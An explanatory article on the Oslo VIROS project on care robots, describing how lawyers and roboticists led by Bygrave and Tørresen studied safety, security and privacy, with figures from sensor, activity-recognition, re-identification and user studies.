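# Jim Tørresen and the VIROS project on vulnerability in the robot society

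## What was VIROS, and what did Jim Tørresen do in it?

Vulnerability in the Robot Society (VIROS) was a research project at the University of Oslo on how to make robots safe, secure and respectful of privacy. It focused mainly on care robots, which support the care of older, sick or disabled people at home or in an institution. The project ran from October 2019 to December 2023, and the Research Council of Norway funded it. Its team included both lawyers and roboticists. Lee Bygrave, a law professor, led the project, and Jim Tørresen, a professor of informatics, led the robotics side.

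Tørresen, whose English-language papers often spell his name Torresen, began his career in hardware. His University of Oslo staff page, *Jim Tørresen*, lists a doctorate in computer architecture from 1996, three years of hardware development in telecommunications and aviation, and a professorship since 2006. He heads the Robotics and Intelligent Systems research group (ROBIN) at the Department of Informatics. Besides care robots, the group works on robot surgery, music technology and a four-legged robot that adjusts the length of its own legs outdoors, according to the University of Oslo's *Robotics and Intelligent Systems group* (2024).

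Tørresen had written on ethics before VIROS began, in *A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI* (2018). His group had also been working since 2015 on Multimodal Elderly Care Systems (MECS), a project to develop a safety alarm robot for older people living independently. MECS overlapped with VIROS until it ended in 2021, and much of what the engineers brought to VIROS came from MECS.

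### Money, people and strands

VIROS had a total budget of NOK 25.1 million and grant number 288285, according to *Vulnerability in Robot Society (VIROS)*, its entry in Cristin, Norway's national research register. *New project*, an announcement by LawTransform, a research centre whose co-director Malcolm Langford joined the team, puts the grant at NOK 24 million. The total budget may simply include money from the university as well as the grant. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues, 2023), a review that Tørresen and Bygrave co-wrote, gives the amount as about 2.5 million euros.

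The legal side of the project belonged to the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law (NRCCL), part of the Department of Private Law. Tobias Mahler, also a law professor, assisted Bygrave, and the legal team included Mona Naomi Lintvedt, a doctoral fellow. The grant paid for two fellowships in informatics, which the University of Oslo advertised as one doctoral and one postdoctoral. Adel Baselizadeh worked on robot control as the doctoral student, and Diana Saplacan studied how people respond to robots. According to the University of Oslo, the project's outside partners included three robotics companies, two Norwegian and one Japanese, as well as public-sector bodies and consumer advocates. Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, a law scholar at Leiden University, has been an adviser since 2019, according to his *Short Biography*.

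The work had two strands, one on smart robots in general and their privacy, security and safety, and the other on healthcare robots. Much of the engineering used a single robot, TIAGo, which has one arm and is between 1.1 and 1.45 metres tall. But Khaksar and colleagues describe an aim to test TIAGo and two other humanoid robots, EVE and Lio, in hospitals with nurses and patients and in the homes of older people.

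### Three kinds of harm in one home

In a tutorial at IROS 2021, a large robotics conference, the Oslo team used an example that helps distinguish safety, security and privacy, which are easy to confuse. The tutorial text, which the University of Oslo published, describes a mobile robot in the home of an older person without a partner. The robot learns what is normal there and notifies caregivers when something abnormal happens.

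Safety is a concern because a robot that helps in a home has to come much closer to people than a factory robot does, and it can injure them by hitting them accidentally. In *Tutorial*, his slides for a later conference, Tørresen (2024) also treats mental harm as a safety concern. His remedies include soft materials on the robot's body, software that adapts to the user's habits, and systems transparent enough for people to correct harmful behaviour. Size involves a trade-off between performance and safety, because a bigger robot can reach and lift more but can also do more damage.

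The security risk is that an intruder could break into the robot's software and steal its sensor recordings, or take over its movements as malware takes over a computer. The usual defences are passwords and authentication. Tørresen proposes adding a separate module that assesses the situation around the robot, but lists this as future work.

A robot can seriously invade someone's privacy even if it is secure and never touches anyone, for example by sending video of the bedroom to an authorised care centre all night. The IROS tutorial proposes that the robot should build its model of the person's routine inside the home and send data out only when something looks wrong. A sudden rise in heart rate may be a reason to alert the caregiver if the person never exercises, but it means little if they exercise every day. Even when the robot sends an alert, it should forward only the data that the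 caregiver needs.

Privacy, security and safety affect one another, so a designer can't settle privacy first and then move on to safety. An intruder who controls the arm can injure the person, which turns a security failure into a safety failure. Removing sensors protects privacy, but the robot may then miss an emergency. One type of sensor may not be enough, because a home is bright by day and dark at night.

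### The questions and the hypotheses

VIROS began with four research questions, which the University of Oslo listed on the project's website. How can technical and regulatory choices deal with the risks that robots pose to security, privacy and safety? How does a robot's physical body affect those risks, and does having a body justify regulating robotics as a separate field? Are existing legal and ethical frameworks adequate as robots and AI develop? Which technologies and regulatory models should people revise or invent so that the field develops in ways the public can accept?

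The team also undertook to examine "at least three general hypotheses":

- When robots move from factories and other controlled environments to less controlled settings where they interact closely with people, such as homes, designers and regulators have to rethink how they handle security, privacy and safety. The rethinking should take the form of an integrated assessment of technical, social, ethical and legal factors.
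- Soft law, meaning standards, guidelines and codes that steer conduct without being legally binding in themselves, is particularly suited to smart robotics because the field is complex and changes fast. Legislation may nevertheless have to supply certain basic requirements and incentives.
- Careful selection of a robot's hardware and software will "substantially ameliorate" the threats that robots create for security, safety and privacy.

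These claims are not equally easy to test. Engineers can check the one about hardware and software by building things and measuring them, although "substantially" doesn't specify an amount. The soft-law hypothesis is hard to disprove, since almost any mixture of standards and statutes would fit it. The claim about robots leaving the factory is close to being the premise of the whole project, so its lawyers and roboticists were unlikely to conclude that no rethinking was necessary.

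### Tørresen's part

Cristin lists Bygrave as project leader and Tørresen and Mahler as "Lokalt ansvarlig" (locally responsible), each in his own department. In his slides, Tørresen calls ROBIN the project's "technology partner". He was therefore responsible for the robots and the people who worked on them.

The publication record roughly shows how the work was divided. The University of Oslo lists fifteen scholarly publications from the project for 2023 and 2024. Tørresen is an author of ten, mostly on robot control and on how people react to robots. Lawyers wrote four without any engineer, and engineers other than Tørresen wrote one. *Machine Excellence Tradeoffs to Ethical and Legal Perspectives*, a four-page conference paper by Tørresen, Saplacan, Baselizadeh and Mahler, is the only one of the fifteen that engineers and a lawyer wrote together. The review by Khaksar and colleagues, including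 Bygrave, is another joint text.

Tutorials and workshops brought the two sides together more often. At RO-MAN 2021, Tørresen organised a tutorial on robots in healthcare with Saplacan, Mahler and Fosch-Villaronga (Leiden University, *Robots and Society (RO-SO) Tutorial at RO-MAN 2021 Conference*, 2021). Its topics ranged from legal standards to whether the field needs new concepts. The IROS tutorial followed online on 27 September 2021 (University of Oslo, *Ethical and Legal Assessments Related to Robots and Systems*, 2021). In 2023, Tørresen, Saplacan and Mahler held a workshop on ethical, legal and user perspectives on social and assistive robots (ELUPSAR) at the European Conference on Mobile Robots.

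The project's own symposia centred more on the lawyers. The Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law (NRCCL) held one on 12 September 2019, just before the official start, and the programme, *Cybersecurity, AI and Robotics* (2019), lists no speaker from ROBIN. ROBIN had a somewhat larger role in the symposium of 28 September 2022, and NRCCL's *Vulnerability in the Robot Society* (2022) names it as the collaborating group. Tørresen had ten minutes to introduce the technology, and participants could watch a robot demonstration during registration and the coffee break.

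### How lawyers and engineers worked together

Lintvedt's doctoral project is the clearest example of the method. Bygrave supervised it and Tørresen co-supervised it, according to the University of Oslo. It is unusual for an engineer to co-supervise a law thesis. The university describes the approach as "law on the ground": Lintvedt would start with robots under development at ROBIN and work out which legal questions they raised, instead of starting with a statute and asking how it applied to robots.

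One such question concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which also applies in Norway. The GDPR binds whoever decides to use a robot, such as a hospital, but not the company that designed it. A manufacturer can therefore make the choices that matter most for privacy without having to meet the law's requirement of data protection by design. A related problem is how to apply data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs. Lawyers need engineers to tell them how much data a robot needs to operate safely near people. Lintvedt also planned to compare European and Japanese debates, because the project's Japanese partner might design a robot around cultural assumptions that a Norwegian buyer would never notice.

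Under this method, the engineers treated legal limits as design requirements. If the law restricts what data may leave the home, the robot has to do its computing on board, with software light enough to run there. Baselizadeh and colleagues addressed this problem by building a system that runs on the robot and predicts a user's movements. If the law requires robots to use less personal data, the choice of camera is a legal as well as a technical matter, so ROBIN's sensor experiments mattered to the lawyers.

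VIROS researchers could work together without agreeing. In *Thermal Imaging in Robotics as a Privacy Enhancing or Privacy Invasive Measure?* (2022), a VIROS paper, Lintvedt criticises roboticists who replace ordinary cameras with thermal ones because they assume thermal images are not personal data. The works she cites for that view include an article by Tørresen, her co-supervisor. She also thanks her VIROS colleagues and asks for more work across disciplines, with legal scholars clarifying what counts as personal data in robotics. This is decent evidence that the exchange between disciplines was real, since an engineering group working alone would probably not have had its idea of privacy challenged from inside the project.

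The joint paper with Mahler examines the same conflict from the engineers' perspective. ROBIN, at the University of Oslo, lists several paradoxes in its summary of the paper. More sensors make a robot more accurate and safer. A robot that knows its user well will behave better towards that user, much as people adapt to their friends. The more data developers use while building a system, the less the finished system needs to collect, so strict limits on data in the laboratory may lead to more collection in the home.

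### Why Tørresen works with lawyers

Some of his reasons are practical. Roboticists at the IROS tutorial heard that legal requirements are binding, that supervisory authorities can impose heavy fines under the GDPR, and that Europe is an attractive market for robots. They also heard a prediction that the EU would soon place new duties on high-risk AI, and advice to consider those duties while designing smart robots. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Tørresen had also faced legal constraints in his own work. Among the difficulties of an earlier mental-health project, he lists data-protection rules that limited access to data and a long approval process before researchers could collect their own.

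Another reason is how people behave. In the abstract of an October 2024 talk, Umeå University's *#frAIday* (2024), he argues that humans act largely on intuition and rely heavily on non-verbal communication, and that robots must account for this to be safe and easy to use. Engineering alone does not supply that knowledge, so he works with psychologists as well as lawyers. The stated aim of the work with lawyers is to develop technology and proposals for regulation side by side.

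The IROS tutorial also presents ethical problems as research opportunities that can lead to more useful systems. This optimistic view works best where a problem has a technical remedy, and Tørresen seems aware of that limit. The 2024 slides add a fourth concern to privacy, security and safety, which is that people may lose contact with other humans, and he offers no technical remedy for it. Instead, he says that politicians and society decide how the technology develops as much as its providers do, and that researchers can contribute to a balanced public discussion. He wants quality of life to count for at least as much as saving money. He says he would accept a robot's help in his own old age, depending on how easy it is to use, how well it performs and, to some extent, how it looks.

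### After 2023

No final report from VIROS to the Research Council seems to be public. The project's Cristin entry has not changed since February 2021, when the only finding to report was a gap in EU rules on medical devices, so readers have to gather the project's results from the individual papers. Some work continued past the official end date. ROBIN's overview from April 2024 lists the project's years as 2019–2024, and Lintvedt expected to submit her thesis in September 2024.

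VIROS has no obvious direct successor either. The closest project at ROBIN is Predictive and Intuitive Robot Companion, which runs from 2020 to 2027. It also uses TIAGo and aims at home care, but its goals come from psychology and robot control, and it has no legal component. Tørresen's work on law and ethics has moved mainly to professional workshops and committees. The *ICRA 2024 Workshop on Robot Ethics* (2024) covered ethical, legal and user perspectives in May of that year. A dormant committee on robot ethics at the IEEE, the international engineers' association, also resumed work in 2024, with Tørresen as corresponding co-chair. The IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *CASE 2025 Workshop* (2025) announced another meeting under that committee, to be held in Los Angeles in August 2025.

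## Can a care robot monitor a person and still protect privacy?

A care robot can recognise much of what a person is doing without a colour camera. Tørresen's group has built systems that do this with thermal cameras, depth cameras, laser scanners and wearable sensors. But data from these sensors can still help identify the person, and a thermal camera can pick up bodily changes that a colour camera would miss. The group usually calls its systems "privacy-preserving", but the evidence supports a weaker claim, that they reveal less than colour video does.

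### More data or less

*Machine Excellence Tradeoffs to Ethical and Legal Perspectives*, the 2023 paper that the engineers wrote with Mahler, describes a conflict for designers. People appreciate technology that adapts to them, which requires data about them, but privacy advice is to share as little as possible. Some apps and internet services collect data they don't need, so they could collect less without any loss to their users. Other systems depend on the data, and the paper's example is medical diagnostics. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, tends to work better with more examples. Faster computers have also made it practical to train on very large collections, so developers have one less reason to limit what they collect.

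The authors think the best balance between monitoring and privacy depends on the application, and that attention to the conflict can make people more aware of this. That is reasonable, but the designer of a care robot still has to work out the right balance for each task. A robot that hands someone a cup needs to know where the person's arm will be in the next second, and it can then discard the data. A robot that monitors someone's walking for signs of slow decline would need months of records.

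Careful data minimisation can often improve a model's performance as well as reduce storage and computing costs, according to *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the technical research. But collecting less data may protect people less than they expect. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024), Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues adapted several algorithms to minimise data and found a mismatch between the privacy people expect from minimisation and the privacy they get.

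Deleting data has limits too. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018), an earlier Oslo paper on sensors and robots for older people, considers a home robot that deletes its data from time to time. If developers have already used the data to train an algorithm, traces of it survive there. Ideally they would remove the data from the training set and retrain the algorithm, but Schulz, Herstad and Holone warn that this may be impossible. A robot's model of someone's daily routine could therefore still reflect last month's habits after the robot had deleted last month's recordings.

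### Predicting movement without colour video

A robot that works close to people needs some idea of where they are about to move, because it takes time to stop or change course. Baselizadeh, Khaksar and colleagues (2023), who included Tørresen, built a system for this and described it in *Privacy-Preserving User Pose Prediction for Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction*. It works roughly as follows:

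1. A thermal camera and a depth camera record the user. The thermal camera measures the heat that surfaces give off, and the depth camera measures how far away they are. Neither captures the colour and texture that make a face easy to recognise in ordinary video.
2. Software uses the recordings to estimate the user's current pose, meaning the position of the body and limbs.
3. A neural network takes a series of poses and predicts the ones that will follow. It is a sequence-to-sequence network, a design best known from machine translation. One part of such a network condenses the incoming sequence into a set of numbers, and another part turns those numbers into a new sequence, one step at a time. A translation system does this with words, and the Oslo system does it with poses.
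4. The robot can then allow for where the user is likely to be, as well as where the user is now.

The network runs on the robot itself. To make this possible, the team modified the standard design and reduced the computation it needs by 34%. Local processing keeps the recordings off outside servers and lets the robot predict that someone is about to step in front of it without an internet connection.

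In the team's experiments, prediction improved safety by up to 24% and efficiency by up to 17%. These are the best results, so typical gains may have been smaller. The safety gain also depends heavily on the measure used, which could be the number of near-collisions or the distance between the robot and the person. A 24% gain therefore doesn't mean that a robot in someone's home would cause 24% fewer injuries.

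None of the three percentages measures privacy. The claim that the system preserves privacy rests on the choice of cameras and on processing data locally. These are sensible precautions, but they don't show how much someone could learn about the user from the data.

### Seventeen volunteers

Activity recognition, unlike pose prediction, means inferring from sensor data what a person is doing, such as walking, sitting or handing over an object. Developers need labelled recordings to train a system to do this. Baselizadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2024), again with Tørresen, published a set of these recordings called *PriMA-Care*. It covers 17 participants and 27 activities, from everyday tasks to physical contact with a robot.

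The abstract describes data from ten "privacy-preserving sensors". They include thermal and depth cameras, wearable motion sensors, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Ultra-wideband radio can help locate a person. Other sensors measure the forces on the robot and the angles of the joints in TIAGo's arm. These readings can show that a person has pulled on the arm or taken something from it.

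The recordings also include ordinary colour video, because researchers need something to compare the other sensors with. This fits the joint paper's paradox that collecting more data in the laboratory can mean collecting less in the home. The volunteers consented to the collection and public release of their data, and the Norwegian Center for Research Data approved the original study. Seventeen people are too few to represent all the ways in which people move when they have a tremor, use a walking frame or are recovering from a stroke.

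*PriMA-Care* came out in 2024, just after VIROS ended, but it is closely tied to the project, which funded Baselizadeh's doctoral post. Baselizadeh's thesis, *Advancing Safety and Privacy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), covers robot control and using several kinds of sensor together. The group's lidar study came out almost two years after the project's official end date, so it is better treated as follow-on work.

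### What 80% accuracy would mean in a home

Baselizadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2025), including Tørresen, reported the lidar study in *Privacy-Preserving 3D Lidar-Based Multi-Modal Activity Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wanted a robot to distinguish nine activities, some of which involved touching the robot or telling it to do something. They combined 3D lidar with wearable sensors and with force sensors on the robot, and kept a colour camera for reference.

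The team compared ways of combining the sensors' data. In data-level fusion, developers join the readings and feed them into a network. In feature-level fusion, they first condense each sensor's readings into a smaller set of features, then join those. This can help when the sensors are very different, since a lidar scan may contain thousands of points while a force sensor produces a few numbers at a time. Feature-level fusion recognised the activities with 80.73% accuracy.

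Random guessing among nine equally common activities would be right about 11% of the time, so the system gets a lot of information from the sensors, but it is still wrong almost one time in five. A robot with that accuracy that classified its user's activity once a minute for 16 hours would get about 185 of its 960 classifications wrong. Many of those errors would be harmless, and software can correct isolated ones by comparing each classification with those before and after it. This won't help much if the same posture causes the same mistake every time.

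Rare events are a bigger problem. Suppose a robot checks for an emergency that occurs in one of every thousand checks, and it is right 80.73% of the time whether or not there is an emergency. Only about one in 240 of its alerts would be real, and it would still miss almost a fifth of the emergencies. The lidar study didn't test an alarm of this kind, but its accuracy would be too low for one. That accuracy might be good enough for choosing when to offer help, provided the user can easily refuse.

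*Multimodal Transfer Learning for Privacy in Human Activity Recognition* (Rolfsjord, Fatima and colleagues, 2025) reported better figures using the group's *PriMA-Care* data. Tørresen is not one of the paper's four authors, but Baselizadeh is, and the paper acknowledges the VIROS grant along with two others. The team took general-purpose models that other researchers had trained on large, varied datasets, and trained a small additional network to recognise six activities. They tested it each time on a participant whose recordings they had left out of the training, which is a reasonable approximation of a robot meeting a new user.

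A depth camera and a wearable motion sensor together reached 93.14%. This isn't directly comparable with the lidar result, because the activities and sensors were different. In the same study, the depth camera alone reached 92.18% and colour video 96.89%, so giving up colour lowered the result by less than five percentage points. The depth camera did worse on fine movements, such as brushing hair or teeth, which is a drawback if a carer wants to know whether someone is managing their own hygiene.

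The gap between colour video and depth was much wider when the researchers did no training on *PriMA-Care* and simply matched the recordings to short descriptions of each activity. Colour video reached 82.85% and depth only 64.57%. Better descriptions narrowed the gap. For instance, all the participants sat down to talk on the phone, so adding "sitting" to the description helped. Less revealing sensors can come close to colour video, but developers seem to have to provide more training data or more knowledge of the setting.

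### What a thermal camera can reveal

Lintvedt challenged the use of thermal cameras as a privacy measure in July 2022, before any of these studies came out. Her objection goes beyond whether thermal images are legally personal data. Some roboticists choose thermal cameras to hide people's identity, but others choose them because they reveal things that a colour camera can't. She cites research that uses thermal imaging to monitor physiological changes in older people, recognise emotions in children and detect pain, fever or sexual arousal. Researchers have also proposed thermal imaging as a lie detector.

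She also warns that thermal cameras can detect people through barriers. They can do so through smoke and some thin plastics, but not through ordinary walls or window glass.

One of Lintvedt's examples is a robot that stays outside a bathroom and uses thermal imaging to detect falls. Neither a person nor a robot has to follow the user inside, but the user is still being observed. She says designers overlook this because they think of privacy only as control over information, and often only as hiding the face. Legal scholars also recognise other types, including bodily and spatial privacy, and a robot can intrude on these because it is physically present in someone's home.

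Lintvedt ran no experiments, and the research she cites doesn't show that every thermal camera can do all of this. A cheap camera across the room may well miss a small change in the temperature of someone's face. But a designer who claims to protect privacy should check what the camera can detect and remember that better software may later extract more from the same recordings.

Hiding someone's identity can also defeat the robot's purpose. A robot that gives out medicine has to be sure it has the right person, and Lintvedt thinks it would need a colour camera for that. She therefore wants designers to assess the whole robot in relation to its purpose instead of judging each sensor separately. She also asks them to treat data about the robot's performance as personal data where it relates to an identifiable user. On that view, the joint angles and force readings in *PriMA-Care* would need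 protection as well as the pictures.

A robot's appearance can mislead people about whether it is recording them. If it closes its "eyes" or turns its back, the user may feel at ease while a thermal camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. Lintvedt cites "honest anthropomorphism", a principle from earlier legal work that designers shouldn't use humanlike features to mislead users about what a robot is doing.

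The engineers don't seem to have changed their vocabulary in response to her criticism. They used "privacy-preserving" in the title of the 2023 paper on pose prediction with a thermal camera, and again in titles in 2024 and 2025.

### Measuring privacy

A later paper from outside the project criticises this label. In *Don't call it privacy-preserving or human-centric pose estimation*, Baldassini, Pistolesi and Lazzerini (2025), three engineers at the University of Pisa, argue that developers haven't earned either description unless they measure privacy. They complain that researchers evaluate these systems almost entirely on accuracy. Their slides list what the alternatives to colour video can still reveal. Thermal images may reveal physiological traits, depth images record body shape and size, and lidar shows the geometry of the body. Even a series of poses shows how someone moves, which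 could help to identify them when combined with other data.

They propose four indicators of risk:

- A privacy score for the type of data that goes into the system.
- A penalty for risky steps in the processing, with one point for using nearby servers and two for using the cloud.
- A legal label that shows whether the system complies with data protection law.
- A re-identification test, in which a deep-learning model tries to recognise the same person again from the system's output.

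One weakness of the scheme is that its score depends on the type of sensor, which assumes part of what a re-identification test is supposed to find out. The slides also class any processing of raw colour video as an unacceptable risk, which would seem to rule out Lintvedt's medicine robot even if a colour camera were the safest way to avoid giving someone the wrong drug. But the basic demand that privacy claims be supported by some evidence is hard to dispute.

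The Oslo pose-prediction system would do well on the processing penalty because it runs on the robot. The main results of the pose and lidar studies don't address the re-identification test, since they measure computing load, safety, efficiency and accuracy. The group's *Comparative Analysis of Vision-Based Sensors for Human Monitoring in Care Robots* (2024), by Baselizadeh, Saplacan, Tørresen and others, comes closer by exploring the trade-off between usefulness and privacy. Rolfsjord and colleagues cite it for the point that colour video is generally rated more invasive than depth sensing. Such ratings are useful, but they don't establish whether someone could identify a person from the data.

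Rolfsjord and colleagues tested whether the system could identify participants. They kept the same general-purpose models but trained the small additional network to name the participant instead of the activity. Random guessing would have been right 7% of the time.

| Sensor | Recognised the activity | Identified the person |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 96.89% | 74.19% |
| Depth camera | 92.18% | 45.16% |
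| Wearable motion sensor | 65.71% | 33.89% |
| Depth camera and wearable sensor | 93.14% | 49.15% |

This is the most direct evidence for the VIROS hypothesis that choosing hardware carefully can reduce threats to privacy. Replacing the colour camera with a depth camera lowered identification by 29 percentage points and activity recognition by less than five, which seems a good trade-off. But people could still be identified from the depth images more than six times as often as by chance, so "privacy-preserving" is too strong a term.

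The choice of software also mattered. With models trained specifically to recognise activities, identification from colour video fell to between 34% and 50%, depending on the model. One of these models identified people slightly more often from depth (37%) than from colour (34%), which seems to conflict with the authors' statement that colour is far better for identifying people across all the models. But the percentages are consistent with a test on only about sixty recordings, so a gap of three or four points could easily be chance. The authors call the test far from perfect, and it didn't include the thermal camera or the lidar.

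In a hospital ward or a shared house, a sensor that can't distinguish between people helps protect their identities. It gives less protection to an older person who lives alone, because anyone who knows which home the data came from can probably tell whom it describes. For that person, the main benefit of a depth or thermal camera is that nobody can watch clear video of them undressed or in distress.

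## What did users and health workers say about safe and acceptable robots?

Khaksar and colleagues reviewed 20 research projects on robots for older people that began between 2008 and 2020, and found that most paid more attention to what a robot can do than to how people feel about having it around. In the Oslo researchers' own work with users, some older people feared that a robot would hurt their hand or see into the bathroom, and several said they didn't want robots to replace human carers.

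### What 20 projects left out

The reviewers started with project websites, then searched three databases for each project's publications. They included only projects that had a robot the user could control, user studies, and safety features such as an emergency stop. They excluded surgical robots and robots that only provided entertainment or company.

Khaksar and Saplacan each labelled every project with short codes for its topics. Together they produced 1,202 codes, including repeats. Saplacan then sorted the codes into 47 categories and grouped those into themes. Small differences in the counts don't mean much, because the counts depend on one person's sorting and on as few as two main references per project.

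| What the project addressed | Projects out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The robot's functions and equipment | 17 |
| The robot as a future product | 17 |
| Ethics, extensively | 9 |
| Physical safety | 8 |
| The user's autonomy and empowerment | 3 |
| Whether users feel safe | 1 |
| Accessibility | 1 |
| Legal issues, specifically | 1 |
| Psychosocial as well as physical safety | 0 |

VIROS was the only project with a legal focus, so the reviewers were partly measuring other projects against their own. They also mention that Robot-Era, a project led from Pisa, took account of insurance, regulations and standards, so other engineers had thought about the law even if they hadn't made it a main subject.

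The reviewers' count of zero projects on psychosocial safety, meaning a robot's effects on someone's mind and relationships, may also be too strict. They list ExCITE, a European project that lent robots to volunteers for up to a year, among the eight that addressed physical safety, but they also name it as the one project about feeling safe. Feeling safe is part of psychosocial safety, so ExCITE seems to have covered at least some of it.

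Khaksar and colleagues make five recommendations for future projects:

1. Treat the robot as part of an existing care service, and put older people's wellbeing ahead of economic gain.
2. Involve older people at every stage, from planning to everyday use, for example through participatory design, in which users help to make the design decisions.
3. Pay more attention to ethics, law and human rights, especially for people with little experience of digital technology.
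4. Work out what autonomy, safety, personal integrity and dignity mean when robots take part in care.
5. Develop standards and shared technical designs that allow robots to communicate with one another.

They add that following this advice could increase the robots' market share, which sits a little oddly with the first recommendation.

### Robots in older people's homes

Khaksar and colleagues report that older participants in the group's earlier MECS project were reluctant to use large robots or robots that would watch them. They liked Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and NAO, a small humanoid, but saw no use for either except as company. Although the project aimed to build a safety alarm, the participants preferred robots that did jobs for them to robots that monitored their health.

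The participants wanted finished products too, so the researchers lent some of them robot vacuum cleaners for a month. These participants kept diaries and took photographs, which the researchers then discussed with them in interviews.

Saplacan's slides, *The importance of standarization within new technological areas*, list what she and her colleagues learned about robots in the home. The robots got stuck under beds and in cables. When something went wrong, they displayed codes such as "F1", which meant nothing to the user. People wanted a robot to use Norwegian, and they had trouble setting one up or controlling it through a smartphone. One worry was that a robot would "see into the bathroom".

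These complaints might not come up in a laboratory, where a researcher can free the robot and restart it. But how people react to a month with a vacuum cleaner is weak evidence of how they would react to a robot that hands them medicine or takes hold of their arm.

Saplacan and Tørresen also examined robots as a way to reduce falls, in an exploratory Norwegian study from 2022 that the University of Oslo lists among the project's publications. But Saplacan warns that people may trip over a small robot, and that someone with a bad back has to bend down to free it when it gets stuck.

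### Eight health professionals

In a study published in 2023, Saplacan, Tørresen and two colleagues asked health professionals about using social robots with vulnerable people. To find accessibility problems in particular situations, they used the story dialogue method, in which participants bring stories and discuss them together. People can often describe such problems better through a story than in answer to a general question.

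The researchers invited 33 people and recruited 12, of whom eight took part in two workshops. The discussions covered four stories about robots, including TIAGo, robot companions and Romibo, a small social robot. Participants drew on the stories and their own experience to raise concerns about ethics, responsibility, data use, infrastructure, design and the users themselves.

Several of these are problems with the service around a robot, which engineers can't solve by improving the machine. For example, a hospital has to decide who is responsible when a robot makes a mistake, and whether the building and its network are suitable for a robot.

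The workshops can't show how common each concern is. Only about a quarter of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in robots or worried about them. A group of eight can also miss a concern entirely. If one health professional in ten had a particular worry, a random group of eight would include nobody who shared it 43% of the time.

People Saplacan interviewed raised the question of consent. One thought a human should ask whether someone wants a robot at home, because once the robot is there to ask, "it's too late". The same person doubted that hospital patients would always get a choice. A patient who agrees to hip surgery often leaves the method to the hospital, which might treat a robot as part of that method.

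### A robot's handshake

Van Otterdijk, Saplacan and colleagues used video and interviews to study whether older adults in Oslo understood a robot's handshake gesture without instructions (*To Shake or Not to Shake*, 2023). Most did not shake hands intuitively. Some didn't understand what the robot was doing, and others were afraid. The researchers suggest making the gripper and the robot look more familiar and less frightening.

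Marieke van Otterdijk, who did this work for her doctorate, gives a more positive account in *Humans have one characteristic that AI and robots are far from having*, an article by the University of Oslo's communications staff. She says many people seemed to understand the gesture, while some looked to the researcher for help or feared for their hand. Both accounts could be true, since a person can understand a handshake and still not want one. But most people did not respond intuitively, according to the research paper, which is the better guide on this point.

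Age may not be the main reason people find some robot gestures puzzling. In *Age-Old Gesture* (2024), van Otterdijk and colleagues compared people aged 70 to 97 with people aged 21 to 26 over several handshakes and found significant differences only in reactions and interaction time. This suggests that young adults also find some of the gestures puzzling, though those two differences matter in a study of reactions. The study was also small, so it may have missed other real differences.

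Users sometimes welcome a robot's touch. *Age-Old Gesture* concerns a greeting, but a robot can also touch someone to support them. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), a study from outside VIROS, older people walked with a humanoid robot and then answered interview questions. On average, they rated full contact along the forearm 8.9 out of 10 and linking arms 7.4. The type of contact clearly mattered, and the purpose may have mattered too, because it is easier to see why a robot that guides you should hold your arm than why one that greets you should touch you. Although the participants rated the contact highly, their scores on a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots rose slightly after the session.

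Older people also told Van Otterdijk that they didn't want robots to replace human carers. They relaxed after meeting her robot, because they no longer thought this was likely. Their acceptance seems to have depended partly on how little the robot could do, so they might feel differently about a more capable one.

### Feeling safe and being safe

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near a robot, which can differ from the measured risk of injury. In a handshake, for example, whether the gripper hurts someone depends mainly on how hard and fast it closes and whether it stops when it meets resistance. The person being offered the handshake can't see any of this, only an unfamiliar mechanical hand.

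Limiting a gripper's force so that it can't injure anyone lowers the measured risk, but a person may be just as frightened if the gripper looks the same. If the engineer instead covers the gripper in soft, skin-coloured material, the person may feel much safer even though it closes with the same force as before. A designer therefore has to measure the force and ask people how they feel, because neither result predicts the other.

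Fear can also cause injury. An older person who suddenly pulls their hand away may lose their balance, even if the gripper is harmless.

Two exploratory master's theses at Oslo, supervised by Saplacan and Tørresen, studied perceived safety. According to the University of Oslo, Frida Meijer (2023) studied the gripper's material, and Nina Hakimi (2024) studied the robot's height and speed. People's fear of a faster robot should partly match the physical risk, because a robot moving twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy.

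Feeling too safe is also dangerous. Saplacan describes a fire-alarm scenario in which people followed an emergency robot to the wrong place even though they knew the exit was somewhere else. One of her interviewees complained that ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, deals mostly with physical matters such as batteries and collisions and doesn't cover psychological ones. The project's lawyers saw a similar gap in medical-device law.

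### What a robot's appearance suggests

People also judge how well a robot protects privacy by its looks. In *A Qualitative Observational Video-Based Study on Perceived Privacy in Social Robots*, Lindblom (formerly Saplacan), Van Otterdijk and Torresen (2024) showed 50 people with little or no experience of robots videos of three robots. The participants thought PLEO, which looks like a baby dinosaur, protected privacy best. They thought Pepper, a childlike humanoid, was more invasive and TIAGo the most invasive, though they found TIAGo hard to interpret.

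Users can't tell from a dinosaur's face what the robot records or where it sends the data. Lindblom and colleagues warn that people may trust a cute robot more and share more with it. They discuss cuteness as a possible "dark pattern", a design that leads people into choices against their own interests. The result is also awkward for the group's engineers, because they have tried out less revealing sensors on TIAGo. Users can't see that a depth camera has replaced a colour camera, so the robot may not seem more private to them even though it is.

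In *The Effect of Expressive Robot Behavior on Users' Mental Effort* (2024), van Otterdijk, Tørresen and two colleagues showed 50 people 18 short clips of three types of robot making expressive movements. An eye tracker recorded where the viewers looked and the size of their pupils, which widen when people think harder. The robot's appearance, its expression and the viewing angle all affected mental effort.

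With this method, people don't have to explain their reactions, which they often can't do accurately. But pupils also respond to light and emotion, and greater effort doesn't prove that someone misunderstood the robot. And a person watching a clip has no reason to fear that the robot will bump into them.

### First impressions in small groups

Fifty people is a reasonable number for comparing reactions to several robots, since each person can see all of them, but it is too few to estimate public opinion precisely. If half of a random sample of 50 disliked a robot, the share of the public who dislike it could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The two video studies may also have used the same 50 people, which would make their results less independent than they seem.

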